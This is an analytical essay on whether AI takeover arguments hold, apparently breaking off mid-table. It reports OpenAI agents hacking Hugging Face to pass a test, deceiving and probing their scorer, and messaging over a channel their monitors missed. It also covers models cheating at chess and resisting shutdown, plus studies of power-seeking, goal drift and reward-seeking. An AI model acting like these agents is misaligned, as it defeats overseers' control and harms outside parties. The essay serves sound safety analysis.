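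The comparison with water predicts the agents' behavior poorly. Their instructions limited them to one weakness in one program, and as far as anyone knows, no programmer wrote code telling them to attack Hugging Face. The attack came from what the model had learned in training. The agents also studied the scorer and set traps to learn more about it, and water does nothing like this when it meets a dam. People obey the laws of physics too and sometimes seize power, so the fact that the agents obey those laws doesn't rule out a takeover.

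Cotra accepts that the agents' drives are alien in many ways, but she thinks it is silly to avoid talking about their motives and goals when they made plans and backup plans for fooling a grader. Patel replies that people can call them programs if they prefer, but that these programs still gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, objected that there was "no evil intent" and that the agents were solving the kind of problem companies had repeatedly trained them on. He meant this as a correction to Patel, but it is nearly the same as Alexander's explanation that training for success produced the behaviour. The classical takeover argument never required evil intent either, since the imaginary paperclip maximizer has none.

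Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that earlier cheating had been like students looking at an answer sheet, while this was more like a whole class breaking into the teacher's office to rewrite their answers. Mallen's comparison is just as anthropomorphic as Patel's "civilization," but it is safer because students who cheat to pass an exam presumably stop once they have changed their answers, whereas "civilization" suggests an open-ended project.

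In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that human-like descriptions of AI systems predict what they do much better than the alternative. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, similarly warns that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive than they are.

Prediction is a good standard for attributing motives, and roughly the one Wooldridge and Jennings proposed in 1995, but it has to be applied to one motive at a time. You can predict much of what the agents did by supposing that they wanted to pass their test. If you also suppose they had a human fear of death, you would expect them to refuse experiments that might end their runs early, but many volunteered for them.

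### How much one incident should change your mind

An incident can raise the estimated probability of takeover without being a small takeover itself. To update the odds of a hypothesis on new evidence, you multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose you initially give a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that current training methods will, within a few years, produce AI systems that have lasting goals and seek power to achieve them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

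| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is true | Chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack an outside company to pass a test | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| An agent deletes emails and ignores commands to stop | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% |

On these numbers, the attack changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, raising the probability of the hypothesis from 10% to 25%, though nobody has observed a lasting goal. The deleted emails barely change the probability, because clumsy agents would produce such incidents anyway. Three independent incidents of that kind would raise it from 10% to only about 14%, so Krueger's pattern of three is weaker evidence than it sounds.

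The Hugging Face agents also paid little attention to the people who could stop them, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose that, given the attack, this inattention had a 30% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The ratio is then one half, and the probability falls from 25% back to about 14%. Cotra would probably reject those numbers, since she thinks the agents ignored people mainly because of what they had read about the scorer. If she is right, their inattention is about as likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the probability stays near 25%.

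The same reasoning applies to other conclusions people drew from the attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who heard many people say the attack showed that current alignment techniques don't work. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied any alignment training to some of the models involved, though Alexander points out that this was a guess. If he was right, the attack is weak evidence about whether the techniques work, because those models might well have misbehaved either way. Shlegeris worried more broadly that people concerned about misalignment would claim too much and look foolish when more evidence came out.

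Alexander also argues that the attack's limited damage shouldn't reassure us, just as light rain from a hurricane's first cloud doesn't mean that the storm will be mild. He is right that a mild first case is weak evidence of safety, since you would expect one whether or not worse cases were coming. But forecasters know that a hurricane's wind gets stronger towards the centre because they have watched many hurricanes, and nobody has watched an AI takeover. Alexander relies partly on the steady improvement of AI, which is a good reason to expect later incidents to involve more capable systems, but a much weaker reason to expect those systems to have lasting goals.

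## If an agent is only a program calling a model in a loop, are takeover arguments moot?

People who dismiss the takeover argument often start from how little there is inside an AI agent. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To take over anything, an AI agent would need aims of its own.
2. Today's AI agents are ordinary programs that call a text predictor in a loop.
3. Nothing that works like that has aims.
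4. So takeover arguments don't apply to AI agents, and we can stop worrying about them.

The first premise uses "agent" to mean a goal-pursuer, and the second uses it to mean a loop agent. The third has to connect the two, so the argument depends almost entirely on it. People usually support it just by describing the loop in more detail, as if that made it obvious that the system has no aims. They are inferring what the whole system can do from how engineers build it, without stating that step. And even if the third premise is true of today's agents, takeover theorists were mostly writing about future ones.

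### Wanting, and acting as if you want

The word "aims" can change meaning too. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, the simple abstract device that theorists use to define computation. It follows instructions, reads and writes memory and produces output, and it has no desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he says, that is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency.

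Yudkowsky and Soares mean something much weaker by "want" than Fortnow does. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. A Turing machine could do all this without wanting anything in Fortnow's sense. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect this behaviour to come from training, so calling it a property of training is not an objection to their view.

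Fortnow himself mentions Rice's theorem, which is a good reason to distrust inferences from mechanism to behaviour. By this theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. You can still prove things about particular programs, but you can infer almost nothing about how something will behave just from knowing that it is a Turing machine. One commenter asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can produce things that at least appear to have desires.

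Sceptics are responding to a claim that people actually make. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". You can reject that claim and still accept the takeover argument, which requires only a system that stays in operation because doing so serves its goal.

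### A chess engine is a loop too

Chess engines are a good test of the hidden step, because a classical engine is also a loop around something simple. It has an evaluation function e, which gives any position s a score, and a search program that applies it again and again. The search calculates a value V(s) by looking at every position s′ that one legal move can reach:

- On the engine's turn, V(s) is the highest available V(s′).
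- On the opponent's turn, V(s) is the lowest available V(s′).
- At the depth limit, the search stops and V(s) = e(s).

Suppose a chess engine's evaluation function, e, only counts pieces, with a pawn worth one point and a knight worth three. The engine can leave a pawn where the opponent can take it. Right after the capture, the score is −1. But if taking the pawn always lets the engine win a knight a few moves later, the search returns +2. The engine then leaves the pawn there, which sets a trap even though nothing in e represents traps.

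*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the same online supplement, recounts how Garry Kasparov learned this by losing. In 1989, as world champion, he said that a machine would always remain a machine and would never beat him. In 1996, he played a match against IBM's Deep Blue, which combined a fairly crude evaluation function with an enormous search. When it offered him a pawn, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost to Deep Blue a year later.

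Newer chess engines use neural networks, and the whole engine is still stronger than the network alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a bot using only the move-choosing network of the engine Leela Chess Zero reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best humans. With its search program, Leela competes with Stockfish to be the strongest engine in the world. The paper's main finding is that the network itself had also learned to look ahead, although it only outputs a choice of move. Describing the network as only predicting the next move therefore doesn't tell you what happens inside it, and describing a language model as only predicting the next word may not tell you much either.

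The chess engine supports the case for takeover risk less than this suggests, because assuming that an engine is "trying to win" lets us predict its moves very well but nothing it does off the board. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* that no engine resists being switched off just before checkmate. A forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, adds that an engine doesn't look for more games to win or react when its opponent makes an illegal move.

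A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied to the post by arguing that chess engines do pursue a goal and are safe because they are narrow. An engine has so few possible outputs that you could list them all and check that none is dangerous. Like AlphaGo, it also plans without strategic awareness. It has no representation of its own off switch, so the fact that it doesn't resist shutdown is weak evidence about how a system with such a representation would behave.

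A chess engine can only output chess moves, but loop agents aren't confined in this way. When Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, many of them cheated, and some used Stockfish itself to help them win, as Fortune (2025) reported. The models had access to other software, so they could try to win by means other than chess moves, but as far as anyone knows, their attempts ended with the game.

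### Who says the arguments are moot?

Newport comes close to the numbered argument in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a podcast episode from autumn 2025. He was responding to an interview in which Yudkowsky warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Newport calls a language model a "word guesser" and an agent "just a normal program" that calls the model many times, and he says "there are no intentions."

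Yudkowsky described a hacking test in which an agent running OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that nobody had switched on. The agent found a way out of its own part of the system, started the server and retrieved the flag, the hidden text it was supposed to find. Newport thinks the model was probably repeating a standard workaround for this kind of fault from its training data. He says the agent couldn't have been trying to escape, because neither the model nor the program calling it had any intention or memory.

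Newport may well be right about where the workaround came from, but a human hacker could have learned it from the same articles and still used it for a purpose. His claim about memory is true only of the model, because the agent's harness keeps a history and includes it in every prompt, as he explains in a later essay.

Most of the episode defends a separate claim, that nobody has a realistic way to build superintelligence. Newport compares people who worry about controlling it to a bioethicist who spends twenty years working out how high a fence must be to hold a velociraptor. This argument doesn't shift between meanings of "agent", because it is about capability. But it relies on his views that a language model could write better AI code than any human only if it had seen such code in training, and that coding models were levelling off.

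Chess also counts against that view. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, as *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes, so it didn't need examples of superhuman play. Reinforcement learning can similarly take language models beyond the examples they were trained on, at least where a program can check the answer. By January 2026, Newport himself was calling coding agents impressive. Later that year, Goedecke wrote that he was seeing new mathematical results from language models almost every day.

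Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic impact of AI, dismisses takeover more firmly in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He sees no reason to think that even a superintelligent AI would do anything except "sit there waiting for some input from us". A language model does wait for input, but a harness sends it new input automatically, and in July OpenAI left some of its agents running for days.

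Kaplan wrote his article the day after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, and he took the attack as support for his view. He wrote that after escaping, the program set no independent goals but "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results". He may be right that nothing the agents did served a purpose beyond the test, but "dutifully" was a bad guess, because they had spent days trying to fool their scorer.

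He also says that an AI which departs from its instructions has a bug, and that this is quite different from having its own goals. That is sometimes true, but if a system makes competent plans based on the bug, theorists would call the result a misaligned goal, and calling it a bug doesn't make the plans less competent.

Even these critics think AI can cause harm. Kaplan wants government standards and a body of independent experts to test powerful systems. Fortnow worries about people misusing AI or trusting it too much. In the podcast episode, Newport compares a loop agent to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back, which may destroy your television without intending to.

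### Sceptics who want the loops restricted

By the summer of 2026, Newport was using the simplicity of agents as a reason to restrict them. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport argues that a language model produces text that could plausibly occur in its training data, and that such text can violate human norms. A junior engineer asked to break into a test server would understand that stealing the answers defeats the purpose, but a language model may propose stealing them because that is a plausible way to continue the text. Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" for companies to connect such an unpredictable source of plans to powerful tools and leave it unsupervised for days.

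Newport contrasts these agents with Tesla's self-driving software, with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and with Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Nobody fears that any of them will go rogue, and he credits this to their better ways of making and evaluating plans. Their narrowness probably explains much of it too. AlphaFold can't hack a server, however it makes its predictions. Commenters pointed out that such systems can't do the general software work that people buy agents for, and that the companies that own AlphaFold and Tesla's software also build language models. If another planning method already did this work better, those companies would be well placed to use it.

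Another commenter asked whether Newport had described the paperclip maximizer again. The two ideas are similar, but Newport expects AI to behave erratically, while takeover theorists expect it to pursue a goal consistently.

In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio objects to how people count agents. He says the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were one model run 1,200 times, so running a thousand agents gives you a thousand chances to catch a mistake or to repeat it. He calls the group a "stochastic flock", after the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine their training text.

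That is nearly right, since almost all the agents in the attack ran on one model. Their agreement should be discounted for that reason, but sharing a model gives little reason to worry less about takeover. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than systems trained differently, and a thousand copies can still work on a thousand things at once.

Salvaggio also explains that engineers now train models by giving them questions with checkable answers and rewarding the text that leads to correct ones. As a result, he says, models working as agents are "essentially playing capture-the-flag even when there is no flag". Although he rejects talk of minds, he is describing a tendency that carries over from one kind of task to another. His account is quite close to that of Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who says that this sort of training gives models goals based on success.

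Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the attack. She argues that talk of autonomy or intent "where it doesn't exist" lets the company escape responsibility and makes its models look unstoppable.

Goedecke replies that human-like descriptions don't excuse anybody. If overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would be to blame even though the interns had intentions. His logic is right, but Khlaaf could still be right about the effect of such descriptions, because people may blame the machine and a company may encourage them to. But a description that suits OpenAI can also be accurate, so her criticism doesn't settle whether its agents pursue goals.

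Of these critics, Boudry comes closest to addressing the premise that takeover arguments need. In *What Does AI Want?*, he separates two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and include a strong impulse to stay alive, while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no interest in their own survival. He expects AI systems to develop drives of the first kind only if they reproduce and compete in the wild for a very long time, and he thinks doom scenarios confuse the two meanings.

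This objection is like the charge of equivocation. It applies well to Harari's remark but less well to instrumental convergence, which was meant to explain how a system with no survival instinct could still avoid shutdown. Boudry answers that we should make every goal conditional, so that the system pursues it only while running and subject to further instructions. He suggests adding a rule that reduces the system's reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown.

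That advice is sensible, but it assumes developers can decide exactly what a model learns. A penalty during training discourages only the resistance that the training process detects. In Palisade's experiment, an instruction to allow shutdown worked far better on GPT-5 than on Grok 4. Developers may well be able to give models conditional goals, but they would have to check each model for them.

In replies to readers, Boudry says there is no evidence that the Hugging Face agents resisted shutdown, and that when the company's security team intervened, "that was the end of it". The first claim fits the record, since some agents volunteered to risk ending their runs early. The second is too strong, because later agents built on what the earlier ones had left behind.

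Boudry thinks AI wants "nothing much", but he also concedes that a model could imitate human self-preservation so well that its behaviour would be indistinguishable from the real thing. He would support hard limits on agents that work alone for long periods, and he endorses a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves.

### How "prompt management" misled

Newport's first explanation of the Hugging Face agents described the machinery correctly but still got the system wrong. In late August, reports of "agent swarms" alarmed people. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* offered a more mundane account. If an agent runs for a long time, its prompt fills up with old results and may confuse the model. Programmers therefore have the main loop start a second loop with a fresh prompt, which does one part of the job and reports back. Newport concluded that a swarm is "probably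 better described as a prompt management strategy".

Many coding agents do work like this, but the Hugging Face agents mostly didn't, as commenters quickly told Newport. After looking more closely at the METR report, he added a correction on 1 September. OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, each of which started few helpers or perhaps none, and the loops had begun communicating through the software package service.

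The difference matters for safety. In the arrangement Newport first described, engineers write the program that starts the helpers, and messages pass between a main loop and its helpers, so anyone supervising the system knows which messages to monitor. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but they found a channel that nobody had intended. A security team that thought of the swarm as prompt management would have been monitoring the wrong messages.

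Newport adds that the agents' communication may have been "somewhat expected", because OpenAI had reportedly tuned their model towards cooperation. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on the model's training. The same harness around a differently trained model might have produced no message board, so you couldn't have predicted one from a description of the loop.

He also compares a long run to a game of telephone, in which the original goal is almost certain to come out garbled. Agents did drift into side projects, as the comparison suggests, but hundreds of them kept working for days on ways to pass the test. The main thing they dropped was the rule about which methods they could use. One commenter on the essay noted that the agents probably wouldn't have done much of what they did if they hadn't expected a scorer to check how they got their answers. You can only make that prediction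 by treating the agents as if they had beliefs and a goal.

Newport's recommendations don't depend on his first account, since someone who believed that the agents pursue goals could support them too. He wants regulators to put strong constraints on these loops and to hold companies strictly liable for illegal or damaging activity.

### Plans in plain language

A better argument that the loop design lowers the risk starts from the opposite view of what agents are like. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that loop agents behave as though they have beliefs and desires and make plans based on them. They add in the published version that their case doesn't depend on whether these are real mental states. They find the design reassuring because the agent's goals are in ordinary language that people can read.

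They argue that this eases three problems in getting AI to do what people want:

- **Reward misspecification.** Designers who train a system with rewards may reward the wrong thing, such as picking up dirt instead of keeping the floor clean. With a loop agent, they can state the goal in a sentence, and the language model has a good idea of what the sentence means.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** Even with the right reward, a system may learn some other goal that happened to go along with it in training. A loop agent gets its goal from written text, so it doesn't have to work the goal out from rewards.
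- **Uninterpretability.** People can't easily tell why a neural network does what it does. They can open a loop agent's files and read its plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the rise of such agents should cut by roughly a factor of ten estimates of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe if somebody builds AGI. Kirk-Giannini later stressed, in reply to a critic, that the claim is about people losing control of an AI. If someone writes a malicious goal, an agent that follows its written goal perfectly will pursue it.

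This was a strong argument in 2023, when the typical loop agent ran on a model that had learned mainly by predicting text. Since then developers have trained models heavily on completing tasks, which partly brings back all three problems. OpenAI rewarded an agent for copying a software library, which is a case of misspecification, and the unauthorised message-passing looks like teamwork training that generalised wrongly. Neither tendency was written in any file that held the agents' goals, and many agents joined the attack knowing that it went beyond their written instructions.

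The third advantage has held up better. Investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents were doing because the agents had written so much of it down, whereas the inside of a chess network can't be read that way. But OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' chains of thought during this test, so nobody read the plans in time.

Readable plans also help only if they reflect what drives the behaviour. Newport argues that the agents' sinister-sounding thoughts prove very little, citing research showing that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. Salvaggio takes nearly the opposite view, that the language "is the reasoning". A sceptic can't consistently rely on both views. A harmless-looking plan isn't very reassuring unless the text is a good guide to what the model is doing, and if it is, the July transcripts are decent evidence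 that agents planned for days to deceive a scorer.

An earlier paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), was more cautious about readability. It used "language agent" for a system that can only produce language, and suggested that such systems might explain themselves in ways people find easier to follow. But it said that working out what happens inside them was "likely as hard" as for agents that act directly in the world. It described them as arguably safer because they had fewer ways to act, but warned that an intelligent one might manipulate people into giving it more. Developers later connected these systems to tools on their own initiative, without being manipulated.

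## Do today's agents hold goals consistently over long tasks?

The classical takeover argument is about systems that keep their goals over time and across situations. No real system does this perfectly. People forget what they wanted, change their minds and contradict themselves, but a few have still conquered countries. So an AI system could be dangerous without perfectly consistent goals, though its goals would presumably need to be more consistent than those of a chatbot that drops a subject as soon as the user does. It is hard to say how much more consistent they would need to be.

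### How consistent is consistent enough?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defends long-standing coherence arguments against sceptics. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Coherence arguments start from the fact that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a dollar for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has its original fruit and three dollars less. A system that notices such losses has some reason to make its preferences consistent, which would make it more goal-directed.

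Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists three reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI to be goal-directed. Companies will want goal-directed systems because they are useful. Training may produce them by accident. And coherence arguments suggest that a slightly goal-directed system will become more so. Grace objects that nobody has said how strong these pressures are, or how goal-directed a system has to be before it is dangerous. The pressures might produce software that does a company's accounts very competently but is far less goal-directed than a system that would resist being switched off.

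In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point. They contend that her objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if you state the argument for risk slightly differently. One natural restatement drops the requirement of near-perfect consistency and requires only that a system plan competently towards outcomes people would try to prevent, which is roughly what Carlsmith's conditions do. That makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it also weakens the conclusion, because a system that holds its goals loosely has less reason to go to extremes to protect them. Grace's objection is best read as a reason to measure how consistently systems hold their goals.

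### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some theorists have tried to avoid the problem with mathematics. If nearly every goal favours seeking power, you don't need to know which goal a system has. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state s gives a reward R(s), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count. V\*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The power of a state is then

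Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state has high power if an agent there could do well by many different standards, leaving aside the reward for where it already is.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room containing three other states and stay in whichever it likes. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares enough about the future will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one choice keeps open at least as many possible futures as another, it is optimal under at least as many ways of assigning the rewards.

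The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the takeover argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
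- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals (goal realization) can therefore be true while the claim that the agent will pursue it (goal pursuit) is false. Most people pursue money to some degree, but hardly any try to take over the world.

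The takeover argument depends on agents pursuing their goals in catastrophic ways, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show they would. The theorems concern staying switched on and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that these tendencies would lead agents to accumulate resources at others' expense. Under their definition, an agent that wants to be in the best position to save the whales also seeks power.

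Thorstad then shows that the result is easy to reverse by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 100 out of 103 cases. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose Dreamland. One objection is that a sensible agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same. Thorstad agrees, but if that is so, counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

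Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging because it concerns training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, and with blackmail and murder added to the options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't make him likely to become one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, just as training doesn't assign a model's values at random.

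Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár had already tried to include training in the mathematics in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is an improvement, but whether a trained agent would avoid shutdown still depends on which of those goals training tends to produce.

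*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited kind of instrumental convergence. The paper grants that in many situations you can't rank an agent's options by power, so convergence doesn't help predict what it will do. It argues that such predictions become more useful when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, the fact that an agent with access to one code repository doesn't seek power is weak evidence of how an agent with much more access would behave.

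Thorstad is less convincing about actual models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model can identify an action as wrong and still take it. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined the attack. Neither the theorems nor a chat answer like GPT-4o's can establish what goals trained models have.

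### How long a task an agent can finish

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its records to new software without deleting the old ones. You could measure whether the agent can finish the job (task length), whether it still follows the rule against deletion after hours of error messages (steadiness), and whether it works towards any of the same outcomes on an unrelated job the following week (carry-over). A system could do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

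Task length has the best data. METR gives agents tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. You can write such a curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If h were 27 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person six and three-quarter hours.

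Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. The analysis couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks,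 which might affect the doubling time too.

Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A long horizon is some evidence that an agent keeps to its goal, since one that repeatedly forgot its task would rarely finish work that takes a person 27 hours. The evidence is limited because the 27 hours are human time, and an agent may need far less. Tests and error messages can also bring an agent back to the task when it drifts. When an agent fails, the horizon doesn't show whether it forgot the goal or lacked the ability to reach it.

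Like OpenAI's success rates, time horizons are almost no evidence about carry-over, because each task comes with its own goal.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

Researchers test how consistently an agent holds a goal by giving it one and then pressuring it to do something else. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues stated a goal in the system prompt of an agent that traded stocks in a simulation, then exposed it to pressure towards competing objectives. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model they tested, including this one, drifted to some degree.

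As the agents drifted, they also became more likely to copy patterns from earlier in the record. An agent that has spent a long time doing one thing may keep doing it simply because the record is full of it. This is closer to a habit than to loyalty to a new goal, though it can look like loyalty. Such a habit would be a poor basis for a patient plan to seize power.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues instead measured how much of its ability a model uses towards the goal it has been given. They tested models on the parts of a task, used the results to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. For example, if a model's skills should let it score 80 points and it scores 60, it is leaving a quarter of its ability unused.

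Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed by this standard. Their goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their task performance. Encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Effort towards a goal therefore seems to be a measurable trait that is partly separate from skill, so a more skilful model may not be more goal-directed.

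The research that bears most directly on takeover looks at how models fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They run a model many times on the same problem and split its average squared error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

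Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three invented models each try four times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

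A model that always answers 14 and one that alternates between 6 and 14 are equally inaccurate, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software tasks and other problems. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

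This is the best quantitative evidence on the dismissive side, but it doesn't rule out much. Incoherence is a fraction of the error, so it can rise even while a model gets better at everything. A consistent error may come from a misconception rather than a goal. And an agent that consistently pursues a bad goal will still produce inconsistent results if it often fails to carry out its plans.

All three papers also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. OpenAI's agents kept at their scheme for days in July 2026, which suggests that agents now hold goals more consistently, though that episode wasn't designed to measure this. The alarmed side would have a stronger case if new models held an assigned goal for weeks under pressure and their remaining errors increasingly pointed in the same direction. Continued scattered failures in the newest models on longer runs would instead strengthen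 the accident theory.

### An aim that carries over

Carry-over is the hardest of the three to measure, because one plausible lasting aim usually doesn't show in a model's behavior. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The model might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, models with either aim behave the same way.

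Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too.

Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, such as single rather than double quotation marks. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then get ordinary coding tasks. A model that mostly serves users will follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, and a reward-seeker will follow the grader's.

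The documents never show an AI following the grader, since a model could imitate that. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They always contrasted the grader's preferences with someone else's, because in early trials that described only one party's preferences, models inferred that everyone else shared them.

They measure the result on a log-odds scale, where logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r)):

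Gap = logit(rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate of that style when the other party prefers it)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they had trained that version less thoroughly.

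They then applied the method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later copies had just become more responsive to invented documents in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

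Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tried honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
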